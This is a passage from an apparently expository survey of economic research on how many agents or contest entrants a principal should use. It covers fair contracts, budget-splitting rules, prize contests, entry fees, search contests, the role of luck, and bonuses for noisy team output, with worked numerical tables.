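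Chen and colleagues question whether fairness requires equal shares, noting that most legislation demands equal pay only for similar work. They call a contract fair if no agent would gain by swapping shares with another, once everyone has adjusted their effort to the swap. When the agents are substitutes or their contributions add up, the best fair contract gives each paid agent the larger of the share it needs and a common minimum. In the two-agent example the minimum is about 0.133, so the stronger agent gets 0.133, the weaker one gets 0.2, and the principal keeps 0.5. The stronger agent doesn't envy the larger share, because after a swap the weaker agent would stop working and the project would succeed less often. Requiring only this kind of fairness can improve on equal pay by at most 44.5%, so in the worst cases most of the loss remains.

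### A budget with no other use

*Luce contracts* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2024) considers a principal with a fixed total budget, such as a restricted grant, that is worth nothing to the principal if unspent. Each agent has its own task and chooses its chance of success, and each further increase in that chance takes more effort than the last. The principal sees which agents succeeded and can divide the budget however it likes.

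Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that an optimal contract must give the whole budget to the agents who succeed, and nothing to those who fail. Suppose the budget is 1, there are two agents, and a success chance of x costs an agent x²/2. If the principal pays 0.5 for each success, each agent chooses a chance of 0.5, and some of the budget goes unspent whenever either fails. If the principal pays each agent 0.5 only when both succeed, each agent's best choice is half the other's chance, so the only equilibrium is for neither to try. If the principal splits the budget equally among those who succeed, a successful agent gets 1 if the other fails and 0.5 if both succeed, and each agent chooses a chance of 2/3.

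The general proof is harder than this example suggests, because offering leftover money to one agent can discourage another, who now faces a stronger competitor. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that the principal can still always use the money to make at least one agent try harder without making any other try less hard. They assume that the budget is too small to make any one agent certain of success. The example is exactly at the limit of that assumption, since a lone agent offered the whole budget for success would choose to succeed with probability 1. The theorem also covers larger budgets, as long as no agent is certain to succeed in equilibrium.

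With n agents and an equal split, the principal pays out the budget whenever at least one agent succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ. Each agent expects to receive one nth of that, so a success is worth (1 − (1 − x)ⁿ)/(nx) to it on average. The last bit of effort costs x, so in equilibrium nx² = 1 − (1 − x)ⁿ. Solving this for different numbers of agents gives:

| Agents | Each agent's chance of success | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
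|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 1.65 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 2.17 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 3.12 | 0.98 |

If every success is useful to the principal, it should use as many agents as it can get, although it needs roughly four times as many to double the number of successes. But if it needs only one success, as when all the agents are trying to solve the same problem, it should use one agent. The chance of at least one success is 1 with one agent, lowest with two, and still below 1 with any larger number.

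The case for a single agent is weaker when that agent might well fail. If effort cost twice as much, a lone agent would succeed half the time, while two agents would each choose a 40% chance of success, and at least one would succeed 64% of the time. With quadratic effort costs like these, adding a second agent lowers the chance of at least one success only if the first, working alone, would succeed more than about 83% of the time.

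The equal split also matters. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that the principal can always reach its optimum with a Luce contract, which ranks the agents and divides the budget among the highest-ranked agents who succeed, in proportion to fixed weights. An equal split is the special case in which all ranks and weights are the same. A principal who needs one success could instead give the whole budget to the highest-ranked agent who succeeds. The top agent's reward then doesn't depend on anyone else, so adding a lower-ranked agent can't reduce the chance of at least one success. If effort costs 10% more than in the table, one agent succeeds with probability 0.91. Adding a second agent lowers the chance of at least one success to 0.86 under an equal split but raises it to 0.92 under a ranking. However, if the principal values every success equally, an equal split is the best contract for two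 agents with quadratic costs, even if one agent's costs are much higher.

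## Prize contests and the case for two entrants

Sponsors have long used contests, which require only a ranking of the entries, to buy innovations. In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held a contest for a locomotive, and George and Robert Stephenson won the first prize of £500 with their Rocket. *Acquisition Reform* (Fullerton, Linster and colleagues, 1999) compares such contests with modern defence procurement, where the prize is often the production contract.

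In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) gives a legal reason for offering a prize. A court can easily check whether the sponsor paid what it promised, even if it cannot verify the quality of the research.

### How a prize creates effort

A lone entrant wins no matter what it submits, so a prize gives it no reason to work. The simplest model of a contest between rivals is the lottery contest, also called the Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock. An agent's chance of winning is its share of total effort, like a share of the tickets in a lottery. If agent i spends xᵢ on effort, all agents together spend X, and the prize is V, the agent's expected profit is V × xᵢ/X − xᵢ.

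A little more effort raises the agent's chance of winning at a rate of (X − xᵢ)/X². The agent's best response is to keep adding effort until V times this rate equals 1, the cost of another unit. With n identical agents who each spend x, total effort is nx and an agent's rivals spend (n − 1)x, so

V(n − 1)x/(nx)² = 1, which gives x = V(n − 1)/n².

For a prize of 1:

| Entrants | Effort per entrant | Total effort | Profit per entrant |
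|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Rivals affect an agent's incentive to work in two ways. An agent that already holds most of the tickets gains little by buying more, so a rival that reduces its share gives it more reason to buy. But each rival also adds tickets to the draw, so one more ticket buys a smaller share of the prize. If the agents are identical, the first effect is larger only when the number of agents grows from one to two. Each entrant after the second makes the others work less.

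Whether this matters depends on what the principal values. A company that gives a bonus to its best salesperson profits from everyone's sales, so it cares about total effort and should let everybody compete. Letina, Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Optimal contest design*, study such a principal, who can choose the prizes and the rules for awarding them. When the principal can observe effort well enough, its best design gives equal prizes to everyone except the last-placed agent, who gets nothing. As the number of agents grows, the principal's payoff approaches what it would earn if it could dictate their effort.

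A principal should admit two entrants if it will use only one entry and the quality of each entry is directly proportional to the entrant's effort. Research meets the first condition, because the sponsor uses only the best result, but it may not meet the second, because a firm that does little research may still get a good result by luck.

### Two firms and an entry fee

*Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999) models research as a series of draws from a distribution of possible innovations. If a single draw falls below a given quality with probability F, the best of z draws falls below it with probability F to the power z. Every draw is equally likely to be the best, which explains why a firm's chance of winning would equal its share of the draws, as it does in the lottery contest.

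The quality of the winning innovation depends only on the total number of draws. Since total effort rises with the number of entrants, a fixed prize yields better research from ten firms than from two. But Fullerton and McAfee conclude that when the sponsor can charge for entry, the best number of competitors is two for a large class of contests.

Suppose the sponsor wants an amount of research that costs 100 in total, and each firm that enters also bears a fixed cost of 5, such as setting up a laboratory. With m equal firms, the prize must be 100m/(m − 1), and each firm's profit before its fixed cost is the prize divided by m². The sponsor can charge each firm an entry fee equal to its profit after the fixed cost.

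| Firms | Prize needed | Profit per firm before fixed cost | Sponsor's net cost with entry fees | Sponsor's cost without fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 110 | 200 |
| 3 | 150 | 16.7 | 115 | 150 |
| 4 | 133 | 8.3 | 120 | 133 |
| 5 | 125 | 5 | 125 | 125 |

With fees, the sponsor pays for the research plus every firm's fixed cost, so each firm beyond the second wastes 5. If there were no fixed costs, equal firms would cost the sponsor 100 however many there were. Without fees, the sponsor does best with five firms, the most that can cover their fixed costs. A smaller field costs more because its firms make large profits that the sponsor cannot recover. The argument for two equal firms therefore depends on upfront fees that limited liability would forbid.

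When firms differ, their abilities matter more than their number. In the next table, the sponsor wants 100 draws, there are no fixed costs, and the sponsor charges every firm the same fee, equal to the weakest entrant's profit.

| Cost per draw of each firm | Prize needed | Entry fee | Sponsor's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| 1, 1 and 1.5 | 175 | 3.6 | 164 |
| 1 and 3 | 400 | 25 | 350 |
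| 1, 3 and 3 | 350 | 7.1 | 329 |

Adding a slightly weaker third firm to two good ones raises the sponsor's cost by 64%. The prize can be smaller, but the third firm will enter only if the fee falls to almost nothing, and the two good firms then keep most of their profits. A third firm with a cost of 2 or more would not make any draws. Replacing one of the two good firms with a much weaker one is even worse, because the remaining good firm no longer has to work hard to win.

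The last row is an exception to the rule of two. A third firm helps there because it puts more pressure on a dominant firm that had only one weak rival. Fullerton and McAfee prove that two firms are cheapest as long as the ratio of the weakest entrant's cost to the average entrant's cost never falls as the field grows. Here the third firm lowers that ratio from 1.5 to about 1.29. Even so, the sponsor would gain far more by finding a second firm with a cost of 1.

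### Selling the places

If the sponsor doesn't know which firms are the most able, it could auction the places in the contest, with the highest bidders entering and each paying the highest losing bid. But Fullerton and McAfee show that the most able firms often don't bid the most.

In such an auction, a firm bids what a place would be worth to it if it only just got in. It would then be the weakest entrant, so the lower its own cost, the lower its rivals' costs must be. Suppose there are two places and costs per draw are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A firm with a cost of 0.8 that only just gets in faces a rival with a cost between 0 and 0.8, while a firm with a cost of 0.2 faces one with a cost between 0 and 0.2. Only the ratio of the two costs affects profits, so both firms expect the same profit, about 11% of the prize, and make the same bid. If costs were spread evenly between 1 and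 2 instead, the auction would select the lowest-cost firms, because a low-cost firm could not face a rival much better than itself.

The auction fails more completely if firms already have prototypes of different quality. When the best prototype is good enough, no entrant finds further research worthwhile, so the weakest entrant is certain to lose. A firm that only just won a place would be that entrant, so it would bid nothing for the place even if its prototype were excellent.

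Fullerton and McAfee instead propose an auction in which every bidder pays its bid, whether or not it gets a place. The highest bidders enter, and the sponsor can also give each of them an interim payment. A better chance of a place is worth more to an able firm, so the most able firms always bid the most. The size of the interim payment doesn't change the sponsor's expected cost, because firms raise their bids to match it. But firms must be willing to pay for a chance to compete, and they may get nothing in return.

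### Free entry

In Taylor's model, which Fullerton and McAfee extended to unequal firms, each firm can pay for one draw per period until a deadline, when it submits its best draw. A firm does best to stop once it has a draw above some threshold. Taylor argued that free entry is not optimal because each firm does less research as the number of contestants grows.

In *Search Contests*, Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) found an error in the derivation of that claim. An extra rival reduces each firm's expected share of the prize, but it also makes stopping with a mediocre draw riskier, and Taylor's calculation left out this second effect. Suppose each firm can make at most two draws and each draw costs a twentieth of the prize. By Ozdenoren and Erkurt's formula, a firm with one rival stops after its first draw if that draw is in the top 24% of possible results. The cutoff is the top 16% with five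 rivals and the top 19% with nine.

Firms' standards therefore rise and then fall as more firms enter. Free entry still brings in too many firms for Taylor's sponsor, who recovers their profits through entry fees and so bears the true cost of the research. Firms can expect a profit until the total cost of one draw per firm equals the prize, and near that point they accept almost anything they find.

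If firms can search for as long as they like, extra rivals only discourage them. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that each of N firms then accepts a draw if it is in the top Nc/W of possible results, where c is the cost of a draw and W is the prize. Competition eliminates all profit, so the firms together spend the whole prize on research. With a draw again costing a twentieth of the prize, that means 20 draws on average:

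| Firms | Share of draws a firm accepts | Average draws per firm | Average percentile of the winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | top 10% | 10 | 96.7 |
| 5 | top 25% | 4 | 95.8 |
| 10 | top 50% | 2 | 95.5 |
| 20 | all | 1 | 95.2 |

Two firms are best here whatever the distribution of quality, and entry fees are irrelevant because there are no profits to recover. But two firms beat ten by only about one percentile point, which matters little unless the very best innovations are much better than merely good ones. The result also requires unlimited search. If each firm can make at most two draws, two firms get only four in total, and the winning entry averages about the 80th percentile, compared with the 95th for ten firms. Heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few results are extraordinarily valuable, strengthen the case for more firms when search is limited.

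Fullerton and colleagues tested Taylor's model in a laboratory with 103 subjects. Subjects paid to draw random numbers between 0 and 999, and whoever drew the highest number in each group won a prize. Most subjects seemed to follow a stopping rule, and average effort was close to the theory's predictions, although individuals differed widely. The main exception was a long tournament with many competitors, where average effort was above the prediction because the keenest subjects overspent by more than the least active underspent. Fullerton and colleagues warn that a sponsor who runs such tournaments could drive some of its research firms into bankruptcy.

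In many online contests, the sponsor does not choose the entrants. *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) models a pool of people who each decide whether to enter and how good an entry to make. Suppose the prize is 1, entering costs 0.1 whatever the quality, and each unit of quality costs 1 more. In equilibrium, people randomise over both decisions, and the expected quality of the best entry is 0.57 with a pool of two but only 0.43 with a pool of ten. A larger pool can therefore lower the expected quality of the best entry even when entry is voluntary, because people stay out more often when they expect more competition.

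Ghosh and McAfee find that subsidising entry doesn't improve the best submission, though it may improve the average one. A small entry fee that goes to the winner can improve the best submission, because it makes poor work less rewarding and winning more rewarding. In the example with a pool of two, a fee of 0.1 raises the expected quality of the best submission from 0.57 to 0.58.

### Bidding for the prize

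Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, also conclude that the buyer should invite two firms, but they assume the buyer cannot charge entry fees. They attribute this limit to legal restrictions and the risk of bankruptcy. Weapons systems are their example of what such a buyer might want. The firms cannot sell their innovations elsewhere, and courts cannot verify effort or quality. The model leaves out luck, so a firm that spends more always produces something better.

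In the recommended contest, two firms innovate, and each then names the prize it wants. The buyer chooses the offer with the greatest surplus, meaning quality minus price. A firm with a better product can ask for more and still win, so the reward for winning rises with quality even though no contract specifies quality. The firms bid after doing the work because, if they bid first, price competition would not stop the winner from slackening afterwards.

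Suppose a product of quality q is worth q to the buyer and costs a firm q²/2 to develop. If the firm wins, another unit of quality lets it charge one unit more, so it improves its product until the marginal cost, q, equals its chance of winning. With n equal firms, each wins with an average probability of 1/n, so its average quality is also 1/n. Firms have to randomise because a rival could narrowly beat any offer it could predict. In equilibrium, a firm with a product of quality q charges q/2, so its expected revenue just covers its development cost.

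| Firms | Average quality of each firm's product | Average quality of the winning product | Buyer's expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

As more firms compete, the buyer has more products to choose from, but each firm invests less because it is less likely to win. The loss from lower investment outweighs the gain from more choice. The buyer still needs at least two firms, because a single firm would charge the full value of its product and leave the buyer nothing. Che and Gale prove that the two-firm auction is the best option within a large class of contests.

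Extra entrants are worth so little here because, without luck, a low-effort entry can never turn out to be the best. In Fullerton and McAfee's model, every draw by any firm adds to the chance of a good result, and a sponsor who cannot charge fees wants more than two equal firms. The two papers agree on two entrants, but a buyer who cannot charge fees should rely on that number only if quality depends mainly on effort.

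Che and Gale find that when one firm is much more efficient than the other, the buyer should handicap the stronger firm. Suppose the stronger firm's development cost is still q²/2 but the weaker firm's is twice that, q². The weaker firm would lose money if it offered the buyer a surplus above 0.25, so the stronger firm never has to offer more than that. Without a handicap, the weaker firm stays out about 71% of the time, and the buyer's expected surplus is only 0.14.

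Now suppose the buyer announces that the stronger firm will win only if its offer is better by at least 0.25. The stronger firm loses its automatic advantage, the weaker firm competes more often, and the buyer's expected surplus rises to 0.33, as much as it would get from two strong firms. But the weaker firm wins a quarter of the time, and whenever it does, the buyer has to turn down a better offer. The handicap works only if the firms believe the buyer will do this.

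Fu and Wu study lottery contests in which the designer can favour some entrants or handicap others, and find that the conventional advice to level the playing field does not always hold.

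## When a larger field helps

The models that favour two entrants are mostly about effort. But a sponsor who will use only the best entry also benefits from luck, because each extra entrant brings another chance of an exceptional result. If the prize is fixed, the sponsor pays no more in prize money for an extra entrant and only has to judge one more entry. Another entrant is then worth admitting if the added chance of an exceptional result is worth more than the effort that the extra competition discourages.

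### The best of several draws

Suppose first that quality is pure luck, so each entry is a random draw. The table gives the expected quality of the best entry for three distributions. In the first, quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The second is an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The third has a heavy tail, where the chance that a draw exceeds x is 1/x² for x above 1, so one draw in a hundred exceeds 10.

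| Draws | Even spread | Exponential | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 2.28 | 4.06 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 2.93 | 5.68 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 3.60 | 7.98 |

The tenth draw adds less than 0.01 to the best result with an even spread, but 0.28 with the heavy tail. With the heavy tail, doubling the number of draws from five to ten, or from ten to twenty, raises the best result by about 40%. These figures assume that the draws are independent. Entrants who all try the same method, or AI models that make the same mistakes, provide fewer independent draws than there are entrants or models.

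Effort becomes a choice when agents decide how many draws to pay for. In the search contests of Ozdenoren and Erkurt, for example, each firm draws until a result passes its threshold. Suppose each draw costs a quarter of the prize. The next table shows how adding a third firm affects the sponsor, with and without a limit on the number of draws per firm.

| Limit on draws | Firms | Average draws in total | Expected best, even spread | Expected best, heavy tail |
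|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two per firm | 2 | 2.8 | 0.76 | 3.16 |
| Two per firm | 3 | 3.9 | 0.81 | 3.65 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 0.83 | 3.77 |
| None | 3 | 4 | 0.81 | 3.70 |

The third firm makes the others less choosy in both cases. With a limit of two draws, each of two firms rejects its first draw if it falls in the bottom 40% of possible results, while each of three firms does so only if it falls in the bottom 30%. But the third firm makes 1.3 draws on average, and the other two together make only 0.2 fewer, so the best result improves. With no limit, the firms together spend the whole prize on search, which pays for four draws regardless of the number of firms. The third firm then adds no draws but causes every firm to settle for less, so the best result gets worse.

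### Discouragement and selectivity

Two firms are best under unlimited search, where each of N firms accepts only results in the top fraction Nc/W of those possible (c is the cost of a draw and W the prize). The chance that the winning entry falls outside the top fraction t of possible results is (1 − tW/(Nc))ᴺ for t up to Nc/W, and it rises with N for every such t. In the example, the winning entry misses the top tenth 64% of the time with two firms and 65% with three. Two firms therefore do better than a larger field at any given prize, so they also do better when the sponsor can choose the prize.

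The argument breaks down when firms can make only a few draws, because they then cannot compete away all their profits. Let A be the chance that a firm uses up its draws without reaching the threshold. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that each firm's expected profit is

W × Aᴺ⁻¹ × (1 − (N − 1)A/N).

This is the prize money a firm expects to win when none of its rivals reaches the threshold. The cost of search cancels what the firm expects to win in the other cases. With unlimited draws, every firm eventually reaches the threshold, so A and the profit are both zero.

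A new rival makes another draw less likely to win, which Ozdenoren and Erkurt call discouragement, but also makes it riskier to stop with a mediocre result, which they call selectivity. Selectivity is proportional to the firm's profit, because a firm with more to protect has more reason to keep searching. In the previous section's example, where a draw cost a twentieth of the prize and each firm could draw twice, a firm's expected profit is 41% of the prize with one rival, 7% with five and 1% with nine. As rivals are added, firms therefore become choosier until their profits have nearly gone, and then less choosy. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that firms' standards do not rise again after they start to fall.

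Heavy tails matter to the sponsor but not to the firms, who care only about beating each other and so search in exactly the same way under both distributions in the table above. With a limit of two draws, the third firm improves the expected best result by 6% when quality has an even spread and by 16% when it has a heavy tail. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that when search is limited, for any number of firms, there is a tail heavy enough to make a larger field worthwhile. A heavier tail also justifies a larger prize, whereas adding the same amount to the quality of every possible result does not change the best prize.

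They suggest this pattern fits two cases. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, funded several candidates in parallel under severe time pressure, while the gene-editing method CRISPR came from small groups with years to work. Two cases chosen to illustrate a theory are weak evidence for it, but the prediction is specific enough to check against procurement records.

### The shape of luck

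Effort can also improve an entry directly instead of producing more draws. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) studies contests in which an entry's quality is the agent's effort plus luck. A little extra effort changes who wins only if the agent would otherwise have tied with its best rival. When all agents work equally hard, they tie only if the agent is exactly as lucky as its luckiest rival, so the incentive to work depends on how likely that is.

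Each new rival raises the luck of the luckiest rival. If high levels of luck are more common than low ones, close finishes become more likely, so everyone works harder. If high levels are rarer, both effects reverse.

Suppose the prize is 1 and an effort of e costs e²/2. An agent's effort then equals the probability density of its own luck at the level of its luckiest rival's luck, averaged over the possible values of that level. The table uses three distributions of luck. In the first, luck falls short of a fixed maximum by an exponentially distributed amount that averages 5, so good luck is common. In the second, luck is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width 5. In the third, luck has a heavy tail and exceeds x with probability 4/x² for x above 2.

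| Agents | Good luck common: effort each, in total | Even spread: effort each, in total | Heavy tail: effort each, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.13, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.23, 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.16, 0.80 | 0.20, 1.00 | 0.11, 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.18, 1.80 | 0.20, 2.00 | 0.04, 0.41 |

If luck has a single most likely value, each agent's effort can rise and then fall as the number of agents grows, and in one of Ryvkin and Drugov's examples it peaks at four agents. If luck is also symmetric, like the normal bell curve, agents work as hard against two rivals as against one, and less hard against more. The sponsor therefore does better with three agents than with two whenever this kind of luck is part of an entry's quality, because the third agent adds another chance at a good entry without reducing anyone's effort.

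With the quadratic costs used here, the effect of adding agents on total effort depends on the failure rate of luck, which is the density at a given level divided by the chance of exceeding that level. Total effort rises with the number of agents if the failure rate rises with luck, as it does for the normal distribution and for the luck implicit in the lottery contest. It falls if the failure rate falls, as in the heavy-tailed column. With exponential luck, the failure rate is constant and total effort is the same for any number of agents from two upwards. Ryvkin and Drugov conclude that a principal who wants to maximize total effort should restrict entry when luck has a heavy tail.

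This result is consistent with the advice from search contests, where heavy tails favoured a larger field, because the effect of heavy tails depends on whether luck is a real part of quality or only error in the judging. In the heavy-tailed column, going from two agents to ten cuts each agent's effort by 90%. If luck is part of quality, as with a chance discovery, the expected quality of the best entry still doubles, from 5.7 to 11.4, because the luckiest of ten agents is much luckier than the luckier of two. If luck is only judging error, the winning entry is worth no more than the effort that went into it, and its value drops from 0.40 to 0.04. A sponsor hoping for a breakthrough therefore does better with a larger field, and a sponsor with unreliable judges does better with a smaller one, though both may see equally erratic scores.

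List, van Soest and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, tested how the number of contestants affects effort in laboratory and field experiments. Their theory also predicts that individual effort rises with the number of contestants if favourable draws are likely and falls if they are unlikely. They compared distributions of luck with rising, flat and falling densities, and individual effort followed the predicted pattern in each. Total effort rose with group size in all three. Ryvkin and Drugov point out that the theory implies this, since all three distributions had light tails and rising failure rates. They knew of no other experiment that varied the shape of the distribution, so the prediction that total effort falls under heavy tails remained untested when they wrote.

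### Entrants of different ability

So far all entrants have been equally able. When their abilities differ, adding an entrant can lead some to work less and others to work harder. In *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, Körpeoğlu and Cho showed that the most able entrants may work harder as the field grows. They found mistakes in a 2008 analysis by Terwiesch and Xu, who had argued that every entrant works less in a larger field because each has a smaller chance of winning.

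In their model, each agent knows its own ability but not its rivals'. Suppose that quality is ability times effort, a unit of effort costs 1, and the best entry wins a prize of 1. An agent's effort is then

chance of winning × expected ability of the best rival, if the agent wins ÷ the agent's own ability.

A new rival reduces the first term but raises the second, since an agent that beats a larger field has probably beaten a stronger runner-up. If ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the formula gives:

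| Entrants | Effort at ability 0.5 | Effort at ability 0.9 | Effort at ability 1 | Average quality | Expected best quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Adding an entrant to a field of n makes an agent work harder only if its ability exceeds 1 − 1/n², which in a field of ten means the top 1% of agents. The best entry still improves as the field grows, because a larger field is more likely to include a very able agent and such an agent works harder in a large field. A sponsor who cares about the average entry should admit only two or three agents.

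*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) looks for this pattern in real contests. The online platform TopCoder ran weekly events in which programmers had 75 minutes to solve three algorithmic problems. The data cover 2,775 contestants in 755 contests with cash prizes between 2005 and 2007. TopCoder rates every contestant's skill from past results, much as chess federations do.

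TopCoder's method of forming contests made them close to a natural experiment. It randomly divided each event's entrants among as few separate rooms as possible, with at most 20 people in each. An event with 400 entrants would fill 20 rooms of 20, but one with 401 would need 21 rooms of about 19. The number of rivals a person faced therefore did not depend on that person's skill or the difficulty of the problems.

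Boudreau and colleagues estimated how scores changed when a room grew from 17 people to 19. The least skilled contestants scored about the same, those in the middle did worse, and the most skilled did better. Only about 5% of the observations came from skill levels at which the effect was positive. Most of the other comparisons they could make between room sizes showed the same pattern, although adding people to rooms of 18 or 19 made almost no difference.

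They then fitted a theoretical model to the data and simulated rooms of other sizes. Going from 14 to 25 contestants lowered the average score by 41 points, from around 270, but raised the top score by 386. When the prize money grew in proportion to the number of contestants, the average rose by 113 points and the top score by 1,096.

The simulated gains are less certain than the observed pattern. Real rooms held between 15 and 20 people, so both ends of the simulated range lie outside the data, and the results are of little use to a sponsor choosing between two entrants and three. Only the top two in each room won cash, but the model fitted best when places as low as tenth had some value to contestants, which suggests that they also cared about their public ratings. A sponsor that offers only a single prize may find it harder to motivate mid-ranked contestants.

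### When to open the contest to everyone

Luck can justify an open contest even when every agent responds to new rivals by working less. *Innovation and Crowdsourcing Contests*, a doctoral thesis by Körpeoğlu (2015), proves that for any distribution of luck, the sponsor should admit everyone willing to enter if the spread of luck is large enough. The proof multiplies all luck by a common factor. As the factor grows, the difference between the best of n draws and the best of n + 1 grows with it and eventually outweighs any loss of effort.

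The thesis includes an example in which quality is the logarithm of effort plus luck, and every unit of effort costs an agent the same amount. The sponsor's best prize is then the same for any number of entrants. If luck has the distribution that underlies the lottery contest, an eleventh entrant makes the other ten cut their effort enough to lower quality by 0.085, whatever the spread of luck. The eleventh entrant also raises the expected best luck by 0.095 times the spread. With a spread of 1, the net effect is to raise the expected best quality. With a spread of 0.5, an eleventh would lower it, but ten entrants would already be spending more in total than the prize is worth, so some would stay out without the sponsor excluding them.

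Körpeoğlu finds that less spread is needed to justify open entry when the sponsor can use several entries, because another entrant may supply any one of them. Less is also needed when the cost of effort rises steeply, because agents then adjust their effort less as the field grows.

The Canadian mining company Goldcorp ran a contest of this kind in 2000. It published the geological data for its Red Lake mine and offered $575,000 in prizes for the best proposals on where to drill. More than 1,400 people from 51 countries took part. Their proposals identified or helped to confirm 110 targets, and more than 80% of these yielded significant amounts of gold. By contrast, the organisers of the 2014 football World Cup could use only one emblem, and they invited just 25 Brazilian agencies to submit designs. Both choices fit the theory, although a famous success like Goldcorp's is weak evidence of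 how open contests usually turn out.

### Delegating a search without payments

More agents can also help a principal who pays them nothing. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) gives the example of a grant agency that asks researchers for proposals. Each researcher has several ideas and wants the agency to fund their favorite, which may not be the most useful to the agency. The agency can only choose among the proposals it receives.

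Suppose a researcher has three ideas, worth 9, 6 and 2 to the agency and 1, 5 and 8 to the researcher. If the agency will accept anything, a lone researcher proposes the third idea and the agency gets 2. Suppose a second researcher joins, whose best idea is worth 5 to the agency, and the agency chooses the proposal it values most. If the first researcher knows about the rival's idea, they see that their third idea could lose. They propose the idea worth 6 to the agency, because they prefer it to the other idea that is sure to win.

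In general, if the agents know what the others have found, the principal gets at least the value of the second-best agent's best idea, even if it knows nothing in advance about what the agents are likely to find. Suppose each agent has five ideas whose value to the principal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agents' own preferences are unrelated to that value. A lone agent gives an undemanding principal 0.5 on average. Two agents guarantee an average of 0.76, while the best of their ten ideas averages 0.91. For ten agents, these averages are 0.96 and 0.98.

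A principal with a single agent can also protect itself by announcing that it will reject any proposal below a certain value. If it knows the odds of each kind of idea, a suitable threshold secures at least half of the expected value of the best one. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that a principal with several agents can always secure at least this much, but no more in the worst case, where one agent is far stronger than the rest. That agent can beat its rivals' best ideas with almost any idea of its own, so adding more weak agents makes no difference.

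Competition is also less reliable when agents don't know what their rivals have found. An agent must then weigh a proposal it likes against one more likely to win. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct examples with an equilibrium in which every agent proposes its worst idea for the principal. The agents in these examples either differ from one another or have interests tied to the principal's. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also assume that each agent has a fixed number of ideas. If agents had to work to find ideas, a larger field could discourage them from searching, as it does in a contest for a prize.

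## Measuring a team: when more agents blur the signal and when they sharpen it

When a principal can only estimate what its agents produce, the number of agents affects how good the estimate is. A larger team can make it harder to tell whether any one agent is working. But a second agent working under the same conditions can serve as a benchmark for the first.

### A bonus on a noisy total

Korok Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, considers a principal who runs n AI agents and sees only a noisy measure of their total output. An agent that uses an amount e of resources, such as computing power, adds e to the total at a cost to itself of ce²/2. The measurement error has variance G(n)σ², where σ² is the basic level of noise and G(n) rises at an increasing rate with the number of agents. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a bonus of b per unit of measured output, and each unit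 of actual output is worth q to the principal.

The agents are risk-averse, so they need extra pay to accept a bonus that depends partly on luck. This risk premium is rb²G(n)σ²/2 per agent, where r measures their risk aversion.

One more unit of effort brings an agent b and costs it ce, so it chooses e = b/c. The principal sets the fixed payment so that each agent just breaks even, and therefore bears the cost of both effort and risk. Its profit from each agent is

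qb/c − b²/(2c) − rb²G(n)σ²/2.

The three terms are the value of the agent's output, the cost of its effort and the risk premium. A larger bonus buys more effort but exposes the agent to more risk. The best compromise is

b = q/(1 + rcG(n)σ²),

and substituting this back gives a total profit of nqb/(2c).

Profit is therefore proportional to the number of agents times the bonus. More agents make the measure noisier, which makes the best bonus smaller. Suppose that G(n) = n² and rcσ² = 0.04:

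| Agents | Best bonus (× q) | Total output (× q/c) | Profit (× q²/c) | Profit if effort were visible (× q²/c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 2.21 | 1.10 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 2.46 | 1.23 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 10 |

The best team size is five agents. A team of ten earns the principal a fifth less and even produces less in total, because each agent responds to a much weaker bonus.

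More generally, if G(n) = An^γ with γ above 1, the best size is

n = (1/((γ − 1)Arcσ²))^(1/γ),

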